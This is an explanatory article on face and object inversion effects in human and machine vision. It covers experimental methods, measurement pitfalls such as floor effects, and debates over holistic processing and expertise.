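# Orientation and inversion sensitivity in human and machine vision

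## What inversion and rotation tests measure

A visual system is sensitive to orientation if it recognises things better in some orientations than in others. In people, this sensitivity is strongest for faces. Most adults recognise a face much less accurately when it is upside down, which psychologists call the face inversion effect and have studied since the late 1960s. Many image-recognition neural networks also make more errors on rotated pictures, and networks built to identify faces do worse when the faces are upside down.

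A person and a network can both do worse on upside-down faces, but for different reasons. The person may lack practice with inverted faces, or may rely on a way of processing upright faces that does not work on inverted ones. The network may have had no inverted faces among its training images, or may compute something quite different from what the brain computes. A drop in accuracy is compatible with all of these explanations. Telling them apart depends on how the experimenter altered the images and scored the answers, and on what the system had learned from.

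### Turning a picture and turning an object

Take a photograph of a mug with its handle on the right and a letter R printed on the side that faces the camera. Image-plane rotation turns the flat photograph about its centre, so that all its content stays and only the orientation changes. (A square photograph turned by 45 degrees does lose its corners or gain blank ones. A turn of 180 degrees has no such problem.)

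Inversion means showing a picture upside down, either by rotating it 180 degrees or by flipping it vertically, which swaps top and bottom. If the picture shows an upright mug with its handle on the right and the letter R printed on it, rotation turns both the mug and the letter upside down and moves the handle to the left. A reader can then turn the page round to read the letter normally. A vertical flip leaves the handle on the right but makes the R backwards as well as upside down, so turning the page can't correct it. A left-right mirror flip keeps the mug upright, moves the handle to the left and reverses the letter.

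In depth rotation, the mug itself turns, rather than the photograph. The handle may disappear behind the body, the R may go out of sight, and the back of the mug appears. No operation on the flat photograph can produce this view, because the photograph does not show the back of the mug.

With the centre of the picture as the origin, a 180-degree rotation sends the point (x, y) to (−x, −y), a vertical flip sends it to (x, −y) and a mirror flip sends it to (−x, y). The rotation is therefore a vertical flip followed by a mirror flip. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the general rule that a rotation matrix has determinant 1 and a reflection matrix has determinant −1. The determinant is (−1) × (−1) = 1 for the 180-degree rotation and 1 × (−1) = −1 for the vertical flip.

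Rotating an image by 180 degrees and flipping it top to bottom give nearly the same picture for a face seen from the front, which is nearly symmetrical, but different pictures for a face in three-quarter view or a body with one arm raised. The direction of a flip can also change its effect on a visual system. People see left-right mirror images as more alike than top-bottom ones. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a network trained to recognise objects, but not in an untrained network of the same design with random settings.

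### How a network learns, and how to test it on faces

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights and adds the results. The weights start out random. During training, the network produces a score for every possible label. The training program compares these scores with the correct label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can separate the labelled categories, at least for images like the training images.

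Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks of one common design on upright photographs of White adults, labelled by identity. Each training set contained 2 to 1,000 people, with 1 to 300 photographs of each. Such a network can name only the people in its training set. To test it on strangers, the researchers set aside the final naming layer and read the numbers in the layer just before it. This list of numbers, called the embedding, is the network's representation of the image.

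The test is verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Guy and her co-authors measured the cosine distance between the photographs' embeddings, the lists of numbers the network produces for them. This distance depends on the angle between the two lists when each is treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. A small angle means the network represents the two images similarly. If training has worked, the embeddings of two photographs of one person are closer together than those of two different people.

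AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a same-identity pair scores as more similar than a different-identity pair. For example, three same-identity pairs might have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three different-identity pairs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The same-identity pair scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons between the two groups (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

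AUC is useful in inversion tests because it needs no cut-off between "same" and "different". If inversion somewhat raised a network's similarity scores for all pairs of faces, a cut-off chosen for upright faces would produce many false matches even though the ranking of the pairs had not changed. AUC depends only on that ranking, so it would not show a loss of the ability to tell people apart.

In these tests, both photographs of an inverted pair are upside down. Experiments on people usually work the same way. Carey and Diamond (1994), in *Are Faces Perceived as Configurations More By Adults than by Children?*, point out that participants typically see the inverted faces upside down both when they study them and when they are tested. The difficulty therefore lies in forming an adequate representation of an inverted face, not in matching it to an upright memory.

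### Invariance and equivariance

Write φ(x) for the embedding of an image x, and g for a change to the image, such as a 180-degree rotation. The representation is invariant to g if, for every image,

φ(gx) = φ(x).

It is equivariant if the embedding changes in a lawful way,

φ(gx) = M φ(x),

where M is a rule that depends on the rotation but is the same for all images. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing. An invariant representation cannot tell which way up the mug is. An equivariant one can.

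Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, require the equation to hold only approximately, and add that M should be simple, for example linear. Without the simplicity condition, the definition would exclude very little, because some M exists whenever the image can be recovered from its embedding. That M would recover the image, rotate it, and compute the embedding again. Their clearest example is the histogram of oriented gradients, an older, hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of edges in each small cell. Rotating the image by 180 degrees only rearranges the numbers in this description.

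The cosine distance between two embeddings does not change if the numbers in both are reordered in the same way. If inverting a face only reordered its embedding in this way, two inverted faces would be exactly as far apart as the same two faces upright, and verification would show no inversion effect. The same system could still fail badly if only one photograph were inverted. A drop in accuracy when both are inverted is therefore more serious, because it means the embeddings separate individuals less well.

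Most image networks of the last decade are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters across the whole picture. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) notes that ordinary convolutional networks are equivariant to shifts of the image but not to rotation. A filter that responds to an eyebrow above an eye will do so anywhere in the frame, but convolution does not make it respond to an eyebrow below an eye. The network has to learn a filter for that arrangement during training.

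### Exposure-driven dependence and representational gaps

Orientation dependence is exposure-driven if it changes to match the orientations a system has learned from. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this directly in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*. When they trained networks on inverted faces, the inversion effect reversed, and the networks did worse on upright faces. A representational gap is a difference in what two systems encode or compute that remains when their experience of orientations is matched. If a person and a network had both learned faces equally often at every angle, and only the network failed on inverted ones, that would be evidence of a gap.

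Training acts by changing a network's representation, so the two cannot be contrasted as separate explanations. In the experiment by Guy and colleagues, additional upright photographs steeply improved verification of upright faces, while performance on inverted faces levelled off at a low value. The weights store this imbalance and every embedding reflects it. Orientation dependence inside a network's layers is therefore little evidence of where it came from. It is more useful to test how much orientation dependence remains when experience is matched.

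Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from developmental psychology between what a creature knows (competence) and what it shows in a given test (performance). Two systems can score the same for different reasons, or differently despite similar abilities. In one of his examples, people and networks classified pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. People called them cats, but many networks trained on ordinary photographs labeled them elephants, which researchers had interpreted as a basic difference between machine and biological vision. When others trained networks on images whose texture no longer indicated the category, the networks classified by shape.

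Whether the original networks "process images differently" then depends on the scope of the claim. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* discusses Firestone's argument that a bias in one training set does not justify saying that networks in general process information differently from people. The claim is still true of the particular network, which matters to anyone who uses it. Similarly, a face network trained only on upright photographs represents inverted faces poorly, and a robustness test, which checks how a finished model copes with altered images, should detect this. The weakness is evidence about networks as a class only if it persists when the training changes.

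Dobs and colleagues also trained networks to recognise objects and detect faces, giving them as much face experience as the face-recognition networks. These networks did not show the human-like inversion effect. The task a system learns to do with faces evidently matters as well as the number of faces it sees, so showing two systems the same number of images is not enough to match their experience. The comparison with people is also inexact because Guy and colleagues used still photographs with explicit identity labels, whereas infants see moving faces, mostly those of a very small number of people.

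For this reason they claim only that experience is sufficient to produce an inversion effect in a network, and leave open whether it is the sole cause in people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress the same distinction between sufficient and necessary mechanisms in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Finding a mechanism that produces a result in a network does not establish that the brain uses the same mechanism.

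### Why the size of the drop can mislead

The inversion effect is upright performance minus inverted performance on the same task. Its size depends heavily on the system's upright performance. Two hypothetical systems can illustrate this. Both answer "same" or "different", so guessing gives 50%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Upright accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Inverted accuracy | 70% | 55% |
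| Raw effect (upright − inverted) | 25 points | 5 points |
| Raw effect ÷ upright | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Raw effect ÷ (upright + inverted) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 0.56 | 0.50 |

On the raw measure, A is five times as sensitive to inversion as B. Dividing by upright accuracy, as Guy and colleagues did in one analysis, reduces the ratio to about three. The third formula, which divides by the sum, gives a similar result. *Face recognition improvements in adults and children with face recognition difficulties* uses it to correct for differences in baseline. Neither the second nor the third formula accounts for guessing. Upright, A scores 45 points above chance and B scores 10. Inversion reduces A's score by 25 points and B's by 5, so both lose about half of their above-chance accuracy.

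B's small effect is a floor effect. Its accuracy cannot fall much below 50%, so it could drop by only about 10 points even if inversion completely destroyed its ability. The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where the task is so easy that both scores are near 100% and a real difference in difficulty doesn't show.

Floor effects make it harder to claim that an inversion effect grows with learning. In the networks of Guy and colleagues, the raw effect in AUC rose from 0.001 with fewer than ten training images to 0.18 with ten thousand or more. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because a network that performs near chance on upright faces has little room to do worse on inverted ones. The growth is still real, but its size does not directly measure how specialised the processing has become.

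The same difficulty has long affected research on children. Crookes and McKone (2009), in *Early maturity of face recognition*, reviewed studies in which upright accuracy improved with age while the youngest group scored near the floor. In these studies, the older participants always seemed to show the numerically larger inversion effect. Memory and concentration also improve through childhood, so a growing inversion effect need not mean that face perception itself is changing.

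Some studies check for floor effects. In *Face masks disrupt holistic processing and face perception in school-age children*, inversion lowered children's performance by 23% for bare faces and 15% for masked ones. The children were still well above chance in the hardest condition, so a floor effect does not explain the smaller drop. *Relative tuning of holistic face processing towards the fovea* repeats its main analysis with only the inverted faces that people recognised above chance. These checks take little effort, and comparisons between people and networks need them just as much.

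### Why researchers compare faces with other objects

Even a well-measured drop in accuracy after inversion has several possible causes. Inverted pictures of any kind are less familiar, the light in them seems to come from below, and a difficult task may magnify every disturbance. Most of these problems also affect a second category tested in the same way. If inversion reduces accuracy much more for faces than for the comparison objects, these general causes cannot explain the whole drop. This difference is called the disproportionate inversion effect, and *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2022) includes it in the definition of the face inversion effect. In the experiments that Carey and Diamond review, inversion typically reduced recognition accuracy by 20–30% for faces and by 0–10% for other classes, such as houses, bridges and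 landscapes.

*Comparing the face inversion effect in crows and humans* shows why it helps to test a second image category. Human participants scored 90.2% on upright human faces and 81.3% on inverted ones, compared with 94.5% and 94.1% for house interiors. Inversion also lowered their scores by 3.9 points on crow faces and 2.8 points on pictures of fish, but the difference between these losses was not statistically significant. Without the fish pictures, the loss on crow faces might have been mistaken for a small inversion effect specific to those faces.

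The comparison works best when upright accuracy is similar for both categories. The 94% accuracy for house interiors leaves some room for a ceiling effect, but hardly enough to explain a difference of more than eight points. *Orientation-invariance of individual differences in three face processing tasks* reports consistent results. In the same participants, proportion correct fell by 0.113 and 0.148 for two sets of faces, and by 0.001 and 0.013 for two sets of scenes.

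The usual explanation for this disproportion in people is that inversion disrupts holistic processing, the perception of a face as a whole. Comparing categories cannot establish this alone, because people also have far more practice telling upright faces apart than telling houses apart. A network that Dobs and colleagues trained to tell cars apart did worse on inverted cars.

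## How people see upside-down faces

### Yin's experiment

Psychologists had known for decades that people struggle to recognise upside-down faces, but not whether inversion hinders recognition of faces more than of other things. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, compared faces with houses, silhouettes of aeroplanes and cartoon stick figures of men in motion. People normally see all of these one way up, and cannot easily use simple labels to tell examples of the same kind apart.

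Twenty-six students each looked through series of 40 pictures, at three seconds per picture, with two of the four materials mixed in each series. After each series, they saw 24 pairs of pictures, each with one picture from the series and one new one, and had to pick the one they had seen before. Every student did this with all four materials, once with everything upright and once with everything upside down. Each material supplied 12 pairs per orientation, so a student who guessed would get about six of them wrong.

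The average number of errors for faces rose from 0.89 upright to 4.35 inverted, a much larger increase than for any other material. The table converts Yin's error counts into percentages correct and adds the share of above-chance accuracy that inversion removed, to account for differences in upright accuracy. The last two rows come from a later experiment in the same paper.

| Material | Upright | Inverted | Drop (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
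|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (photographs) | 92.6% | 63.8% | 28.8 | 0.68 |
| Houses | 81.4% | 71.5% | 9.9 | 0.32 |
| Men in motion | 80.4% | 72.8% | 7.7 | 0.25 |
| Aeroplanes | 69.6% | 67.9% | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Faces (line drawings) | 85.0% | 70.1% | 14.9 | 0.43 |
| Costumes | 94.7% | 91.3% | 3.3 | 0.07 |

Inversion turned faces from the easiest material into the hardest. The stick figures lost less than eight points, though later experiments with realistic bodies found much larger drops. Yin saw that faces might have lost the most simply because they were the easiest upright, so he tested 23 more students on faces and on drawings of faceless figures in period costume. The costumes were easier than the faces when upright, yet inversion hardly affected performance on the costumes. A ceiling effect may have hidden part of their drop, but probably not enough to explain such a wide gap. The faces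 in this experiment were line drawings without hair, ears or chin lines, so the shadows in studio photographs cannot fully explain the inversion effect either.

Yin also asked people how they had tried to remember the pictures. For most materials, they looked for a distinguishing detail. For upright faces, they often tried to form a general impression of the person, and nobody reported managing this with an inverted face. Yin concluded that a general factor, familiarity with the usual orientation, makes every material harder to remember upside down, and that a special factor applies only to faces. He added that his experiments could not show what the special factor was.

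### Thatcher faces, composites and parts

In 1980, Peter Thompson cut the eyes and mouth out of a photograph of Margaret Thatcher and put them back upside down. The altered face looks grotesque when upright, but most viewers see a fairly normal face when the whole picture is turned upside down. Araragi, Aotani and Kitaoka (2012) take the illusion to suggest that people distinguish expressions more easily on upright faces. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, interpret it more broadly, as a sign that people fail to notice the spatial relations among the features of an upside-down face.

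In some experiments, viewers rate how bizarre a face looks at a series of angles. Ordinary faces and faces with whitened eyes and blackened teeth look steadily stranger as they turn from upright to upside down. Ratings of faces with inverted or displaced features instead change abruptly somewhere between 90 and 120 degrees. This abrupt change suggests a process that stops working at about that angle, and is harder to explain by a gradual loss of sensitivity.

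The composite-face task tests holistic processing more directly. The experimenter joins the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. Viewers see two of these composites in succession, try to ignore the bottom halves, and say whether the top halves match. When the tops are the same but the bottoms differ, people often answer "different", because two aligned halves look like a single new face. Sliding the bottom half sideways weakens this illusion, and the resulting gain in accuracy is called the composite effect.

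Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, gave this task to 202 young adults in Britain and Malaysia. When the top halves matched, participants were right 74.2% of the time with aligned halves and 81.0% with misaligned halves. Inversion usually shrinks or removes this difference, which is a main reason for linking holistic processing to upright faces. The version of the task used in this study has a weakness, because the bottom halves always differed. A participant who was simply more inclined to answer "different" when the halves were aligned would produce the same result.

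In the part-whole task, viewers study a whole face and then identify one of its features. They choose either between two whole faces that differ only in that feature, such as the nose, or between two isolated features. Leong's participants scored 77.7% with whole faces and 67.6% with isolated features. Both conditions used the same features, so the surrounding face must have helped. Tanaka and Farah, who reported the effect in 1993, found no such advantage for parts of houses.

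A whole face at test also looks more like what the viewer studied than an isolated part does, and this similarity alone could improve recognition. Leong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people studied isolated parts instead and later recognised them better alone than inside a face, the reverse of the usual result.

Farah, Tanaka and Drain (1995), in *What Causes the Face Inversion Effect?*, changed how people learned faces to test whether inversion impairs recognition because people store a face as an undivided whole. If so, people should still be able to recognise an inverted face that they learned part by part. When they induced participants to recognise faces by their parts, the inversion effect disappeared. They found a matching result with dot patterns, using colour to group the dots into parts. The effect of inversion therefore depends partly on how the viewer has encoded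 a pattern, so two people can show different effects for the same face.

### Changes to spacing and changes to features

Diamond and Carey proposed, more specifically, that inversion makes it hard for adults to use the second-order relations they have learned to use on upright faces. Diamond and Carey use this term for the distinctive way each face varies the layout that all faces share, with two eyes above a nose above a mouth. For instance, a face may have wide-set eyes and a low forehead.

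To test the idea, experimenters show two faces in turn and ask whether they are the same. In some pairs they move the eyes or mouth slightly, and in others they replace these features with someone else's. In a 2000 study by Freire, Lee and Symons, participants detected replaced features with 86% accuracy in both orientations, but their accuracy for changes in spacing fell from 74% when the faces were upright to 57% when they were inverted.

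Riesenhuber, Jarudi and colleagues (2004), in *Face Processing in Humans is Compatible with a Simple Shape-Based Model*, suspected that the design of such experiments had produced the difference. Earlier researchers had grouped the trials by type of change or shown each type to different people. Participants who see only replaced eyes and mouths can learn to watch those parts of the image without having to perceive the face at all. Riesenhuber's team chose pairs of faces so that both types of change were about equally hard to detect upright, then showed both types to 15 people in random order. Inversion reduced accuracy by similar amounts for both.

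When the same trials were grouped by type, a difference reappeared, but it depended on which type came first. People who began with replaced features scored 73% on those trials and 63% on the spacing trials, whereas people who began with spacing showed no reliable difference. This is good evidence that expectations affect the result, but weaker evidence that the two inversion effects are equal, because a test on 15 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

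The effect of inversion also depends on how a feature changes. People can still see a large change of colour or brightness, such as darker lips, when a face is upside down. If only the shape of a feature changes, and viewers see it within a face, inversion can make the change as hard to notice as it makes a change in spacing.

Rossion (2008), in *Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception*, defended the original finding and attributed the failures to replicate it to differences in method. He also suggested why judgments of spacing should usually suffer more. A viewer has to see two features at once to judge the distance between them. If inversion destroys the ability to see several features together, judgments of spacing will suffer most, even though spacing has no special status in the visual system.

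### A different process or a less efficient one

Rossion's title states one side of a long dispute. On the qualitative view, people see an upright face as a whole and an inverted face piece by piece. On the quantitative view, they process both the same way but extract less information from the inverted one.

Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004) tried to settle the matter in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing* by finding out which parts of the picture people use. On each trial, an observer saw one of two faces, A or B, under fresh random visual noise and said which it was. The noise sometimes darkened or lightened a spot in a way that made A look like B. Over thousands of trials, the researchers could work out which spots affected the answer.

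The team averaged the noise separately for each combination of face and answer. If N_AB is the average noise on trials where the face was A and the observer answered B, the classification image is

C = (N_AA + N_BA) − (N_AB + N_BB).

This is the noise that accompanied "A" answers minus the noise that accompanied "B" answers. Pixels that had no influence come out near zero, and pixels the observer relied on show up as light or dark.

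Seven observers each completed 10,000 trials in each of their conditions. They needed 53% more contrast to reach 71% correct with inverted faces, showing the inversion effect. In both orientations, they relied mostly on the region around the eyes and eyebrows, which filled only 12.6% of the picture but contained 75.4% of the influential pixels for upright faces and 76.8% for inverted ones. The researchers compared each classification image with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the picture. The match was 1.72 times closer for upright faces. They concluded that people look to the same places in both orientations but use the information there more efficiently when the face is upright, perhaps because they have had more practice.

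Rossion replied that finding the same diagnostic features in both orientations does not refute the qualitative view. A person might see the eyes as part of a whole face when it is upright and in isolation when it is inverted, and the pixels around the eyes would influence their responses most in both cases. The faces in the experiment also differed most in that region, so any sensible strategy would have relied on it. The task itself was unlike ordinary face recognition, because observers had to tell the same two faces apart thousands of times.

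Classification images also have a technical limit. They add up the separate influence of each pixel and miss effects that depend on combinations of pixels, which is where one would expect to find holistic processing. Sekuler and colleagues estimated these nonlinear effects indirectly, by measuring how far observers outperformed the predictions from their classification images. The excess was small and about the same for upright and inverted faces. They accepted that the two orientations might still involve different nonlinear processes, and that these might matter more in other tasks. They left open whether their account could explain the composite effect. For Thatcher faces, they suggested that people may simply extract less emotional information from an inverted face, just as they extract less information about identity.

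Murphy and Cook (2017) tested the piecemeal idea in another way, by having observers view faces through an aperture that showed only a small part at a time. If people already inspect inverted faces feature by feature, hiding the rest should barely affect their performance. But Murphy, Gray and Cook, in *Inverted faces benefit from whole-face processing*, found that seeing the whole face does help with inverted faces. This is hard to reconcile with a complete switch to piecemeal viewing. Together with the composite results, it suggests that inversion greatly weakens holistic processing without abolishing it. Part of the remaining disagreement is about how large a reduction must be to count as a change in kind.

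### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Holistic processing may not be a single ability, though both sides tend to speak of it as one. If it were, people with a large composite effect should also tend to have large part-whole and inversion effects. Rezlescu, Susilo and colleagues (2017), in *The Inversion, Part-Whole, and Composite Effects Reflect Distinct Perceptual Mechanisms*, measured all three effects in the same people and found correlations between −0.03 and 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Scores on a standard test of face perception had a correlation of 0.42 with the inversion effect, 0.25 with the part-whole effect and 0.04 with the composite effect. Rezlescu and colleagues advise against using a single term for all three effects.

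Leong and colleagues found a similar result with a face memory test in which participants picked out a person they had just seen from three faces. Participants scored 78.6% with upright faces and 53.6% with inverted ones. The size of a person's inversion effect correlated at 0.39 with face memory, 0.19 with the part-whole effect, and 0.01 with the composite effect.

Unreliable measurement can produce low correlations by itself. As a rule of thumb, the highest correlation to expect between two noisy measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Among Leong's British participants, the reliabilities were 0.56 for the inversion effect and 0.44 for the composite effect, so the highest expected correlation was about 0.5. Noise could therefore hide a modest relationship, but it is unlikely to explain a correlation of almost zero.

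Leong and his colleagues seriously consider the possibility that their memory, inversion and part-whole tasks group together because they call for similar answering strategies, not because they draw on the same part of face perception. In those three tasks, the right answer was always on the screen. In the composite task, the top halves differed on some trials, so there was no match to find. Under either explanation, an inversion effect alone is poor evidence that a person or a network sees faces holistically.

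### Dog judges and the expertise debate

Yin's special factor might be specific to faces, or it might apply to anything a person has learned to tell apart with great skill. To test these possibilities, Diamond and Carey first used landscapes, which people also distinguish by the arrangement of their parts. Inversion lowered accuracy from 90% to 71% for faces, but only from 88% to 79% for landscapes. Relying on spatial arrangement was evidently not enough to produce an inversion effect as large as the one for faces.

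They suggested that a large inversion effect requires three things. Members of the category must share a basic layout, individuals must be identifiable by variations on that layout, and the viewer must have the expertise to use those variations. Dogs of a single breed meet the first two conditions, but only specialists meet the third.

In an initial experiment with dog experts, inversion lowered the experts' accuracy on dogs from 78% to 66%, but the difference between experts and novices was not statistically significant. The photographs showed Irish setters, Scottish terriers and poodles. Eleven of the 16 experts specialised in one of these breeds and the other five in none, so every expert saw mainly dogs outside their own specialty. Diamond and Carey then recruited 16 specialists in sporting dogs, with an average of 31 years' experience, and tested them on Irish setters and cocker spaniels.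 These experts' accuracy fell from 81% upright to 59% inverted, a drop about as large as the one for faces. Novices who saw the same sets of photographs scored 73% upright and 71% inverted.

The finding became the central evidence for the expertise account, but *Beyond perceptual expertise* (Harel, Kravitz and Baker, 2013) points out that Robbins and McKone could not reproduce it with dog experts. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* (Wallis, 2013) describes the argument that followed. Critics objected that Robbins and McKone's experts did poorly compared with young novices, and so may not have had much relevant skill. Robbins and McKone answered that the experts should be compared with novices of the same age, who did worse. Wallis was not fully persuaded, because fingerprint examiners can outperform people of all ages at their own task.

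The same objection applies to the original experiment. Diamond and Carey's specialists were 64 years old on average, and they did not recognise upright dogs significantly better than the undergraduates who saw the same sets. They differed reliably from the novices only in how much inversion impaired their recognition. If high upright accuracy is the test of expertise, neither experiment clearly shows it.

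Campbell and Tanaka (2018), in *Inversion Impairs Expert Budgerigar Identity Recognition*, tested people who could recognise individual budgerigars. Inversion impaired these experts about as much for budgerigars as for faces, while novices showed the effect only for faces. This supports Diamond and Carey, and suggests that the type of expertise matters. Someone who can name a hundred breeds or models may never have had to tell two of the same kind apart, as everyone does with faces.

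Much shorter training can also produce an inversion effect. In *Inverting houses and textures*, Husk, Bennett and Sekuler trained people to identify either houses or abstract textures. Inversion made no difference at first, but it did after five days of practice, and the effect partly carried over to houses and textures the participants had not practised on. It was larger for the textures, which have nothing like a face's layout of eyes, nose and mouth. Diamond and Carey's conditions therefore cannot be necessary for every inversion effect, since learning a textured pattern one way up can be enough to produce one.

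Inversion effects do not seem to require expertise either. Gerlach's group and Rezlescu's group have both reported them for objects in which participants had no special skill. *The composite effect reveals that human (but not other primate) faces are special to humans* (2023) compared human faces with the faces of other animals, plants, and apples. In the error scores, the inversion effect for human faces was larger than for cat faces or apples, but not significantly larger than for plants or for chimpanzee and marmoset faces. The composite effect distinguished human faces from those of other primates more clearly than the inversion effect did.

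Expertise can make people sensitive to inversion, and it probably accounts for much of the difference in how inversion affects faces and houses, but it is not the only cause. The size of an inversion effect alone cannot show whether someone is processing an object as they process faces, a view Husk and his co-authors share.

### Human and monkey faces against animal shapes

Many older studies compared photographs of faces with objects that differed from them in colour, texture and variety. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by building three-dimensional computer models, without colour or surface texture, of one human face, one macaque face, one camel and one elephant. The pictures varied in pose, size, lighting and background, over the same ranges for faces and animals. Participants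 saw each picture briefly, then judged whether it showed a human or a monkey in one task, and a camel or an elephant in the other.

Camels and elephants are a good comparison for faces because they also share a layout, with a head, a body and four legs. In the inverted pictures, the light came from below for both categories, so strange lighting could not explain a difference between them. Inversion still reduced people's accuracy much more for faces than for the animals. Reversing the contrast, as in a photographic negative, also reduced accuracy more for faces.

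The study shows that a disproportionate inversion effect can occur without colour or skin texture, and in telling species apart, a much coarser judgment than recognising individuals. It does not show how inversion affects the recognition of individuals. Because it used a single model of each kind, it also leaves open how far the result extends to other faces and animals.

Jeon's team trained the marmosets in the study, small South American monkeys, on both upright and inverted faces, which is hard to arrange with people. The animals still did worse on inverted faces. Their sensitivity, on a scale that corrects for guessing, fell by 0.31, compared with only 0.09 in the group's earlier experiment with camels and rhinoceroses as stimuli. The training did not fully equalize their experience of the two orientations, however, because they had lived among mostly upright faces before the experiment.

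Across all orientations and lighting conditions, people scored 91% on the face task and marmosets 78%. A widely used object-recognition network scored 59%, close to chance, although it scored 92.5% on a similar task with objects. A network trained on face photographs scored 57%. Because these scores combine all orientations, they do not measure the networks' sensitivity to inversion.

### Naming objects at an angle

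Inversion slows people even in tasks that have little to do with identity. In Diamond and Carey's final experiment, students read the name of a feature, such as "mustache", "boulder" or "chimney", then decided as fast as they could whether a picture contained it. They took longer when the picture was upside down, and the delay was about the same for faces, landscapes and houses. Finding a single nameable feature seems to involve only Yin's general factor.

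This general impairment grows with the angle of rotation when people name whole objects. In *The Time to Name Disoriented Natural Objects*, Jolicoeur (1985) asked people to name line drawings rotated by various amounts in the image plane. They took steadily longer as the drawings turned away from upright, up to about 120 degrees. Beyond that, the increase did not continue at the same rate, and people could name fully inverted drawings faster than ones at 120 degrees. They named most drawings correctly, so a test that recorded only accuracy under unlimited viewing would have missed most of the effect. When Lawson and Jolicoeur later showed pictures very briefly and then covered them with a mask, rotation caused people to fail at recognition.

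The delays in Jolicoeur's experiment shrank as people named the same drawings again, but returned when he introduced new objects. His participants had therefore learned to cope with rotation only for the drawings they had practiced.

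## How people and other primates see upside-down bodies

### Matching postures

*The Body-Inversion Effect* (Reed, Stone and colleagues, 2003) found that people recognise realistic human bodies much less well upside down, as they do faces. For more than thirty years after Yin's experiment, faces had seemed to be the only things that produced such a large effect in people without special training. Participants saw two computer-generated figures in turn and said whether they had the same posture. In half of the pairs, the arms, legs and head were in slightly different positions. Participants also did same-or-different tests with faces and houses. Inversion slowed responses and increased errors more for bodies than for houses, and about as much for bodies as for faces.

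Inversion made less difference to figures in postures that human joints do not allow, although these figures still had arms, legs and a head. The effect therefore seems to depend on how the parts fit together. Reed and her co-authors suggested that untrained viewers may process body positions configurally, meaning by the arrangement of the parts, as they do with faces.

### Whether the effect needs a head or a face

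The body inversion effect might really be a face effect, since bodies normally come with faces. Yovel, Pelc and Lubetzky (2010) found that it disappeared when they removed the figures' heads, but not when they removed the arms or a leg. Brain imaging by Brandman and Yovel also supported this explanation. Areas that respond mainly to faces reacted to a change of posture only when the figures were upright and had heads, even though the faces were hidden. Areas that respond mainly to bodies reacted in both orientations, with or without heads. On this account, an upright body leads the viewer's visual system to treat the blank head as a face.

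Evidence from brain damage counts against this account. People with acquired prosopagnosia have lost much of their ability to recognise faces. In one group of these patients, the face inversion effect was smaller than in healthy people, but the body inversion effect was not.

Later experiments also found an inversion effect for headless bodies, though often a smaller one. Axelsson, Robbins and colleagues (2019), in *Body Inversion Effects With Photographic Images of Body Postures*, point out that Yovel's team had only 12 participants per condition, too few to detect a small effect reliably. They tested 28 people with photographs of men from the front and another 28 people with photographs of men from behind. Each figure appeared with and without its head. The two figures in a pair had the same clothes and head, and differed only in the position of an arm, a leg or both.

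They measured accuracy with d′, which separates the ability to tell postures apart from a general tendency to answer "same":

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the proportion of identical pairs that a person calls "same", and F is the proportion of different pairs that the person wrongly calls "same". The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone who answers "same" to 84% of identical pairs and 16% of different ones has a d′ of about 2.

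| Figures | Upright d′ | Inverted d′ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front view, whole | 1.95 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Front view, headless | 1.85 | 1.33 | 0.52 |
| Back view, whole | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Back view, headless | 0.92 | 1.04 | −0.12 |

Whole figures seen from behind also produced the effect, so it does not require a visible face. The result for headless figures is less clear. Inversion reduced d′ for headless figures seen from the front, but only just significantly (p = 0.048), and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers combined speed and accuracy in one score. For headless figures seen from behind, neither measure showed an effect. These results do not establish that the effect shrinks as the picture suggests a face less strongly, because the front and back views showed different men in slightly different poses, and the experiment found no reliable evidence that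 removing the head mattered more in one view than in the other.

With both views combined, inversion impaired accuracy more for whole figures than for headless ones. The heads in each pair were identical, so they could not reveal the answer and must have helped in some other way. Axelsson and her co-authors suggest that the visual system is most sensitive to bodies in the form people usually see, upright and with a head.

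### Where people look

People also look at different parts of upright and inverted bodies. Arizpe, McKean and colleagues (2017), in *Where You Look Matters for Body Perception*, tracked the eyes of 16 adults during the posture task. Participants looked mostly at the part of the figure nearer the top of the screen, which was the upper body when the figure was upright and the lower body when it was inverted. The head's angle differed between the postures in a pair, so someone looking at the legs of an inverted figure could easily miss a useful clue.

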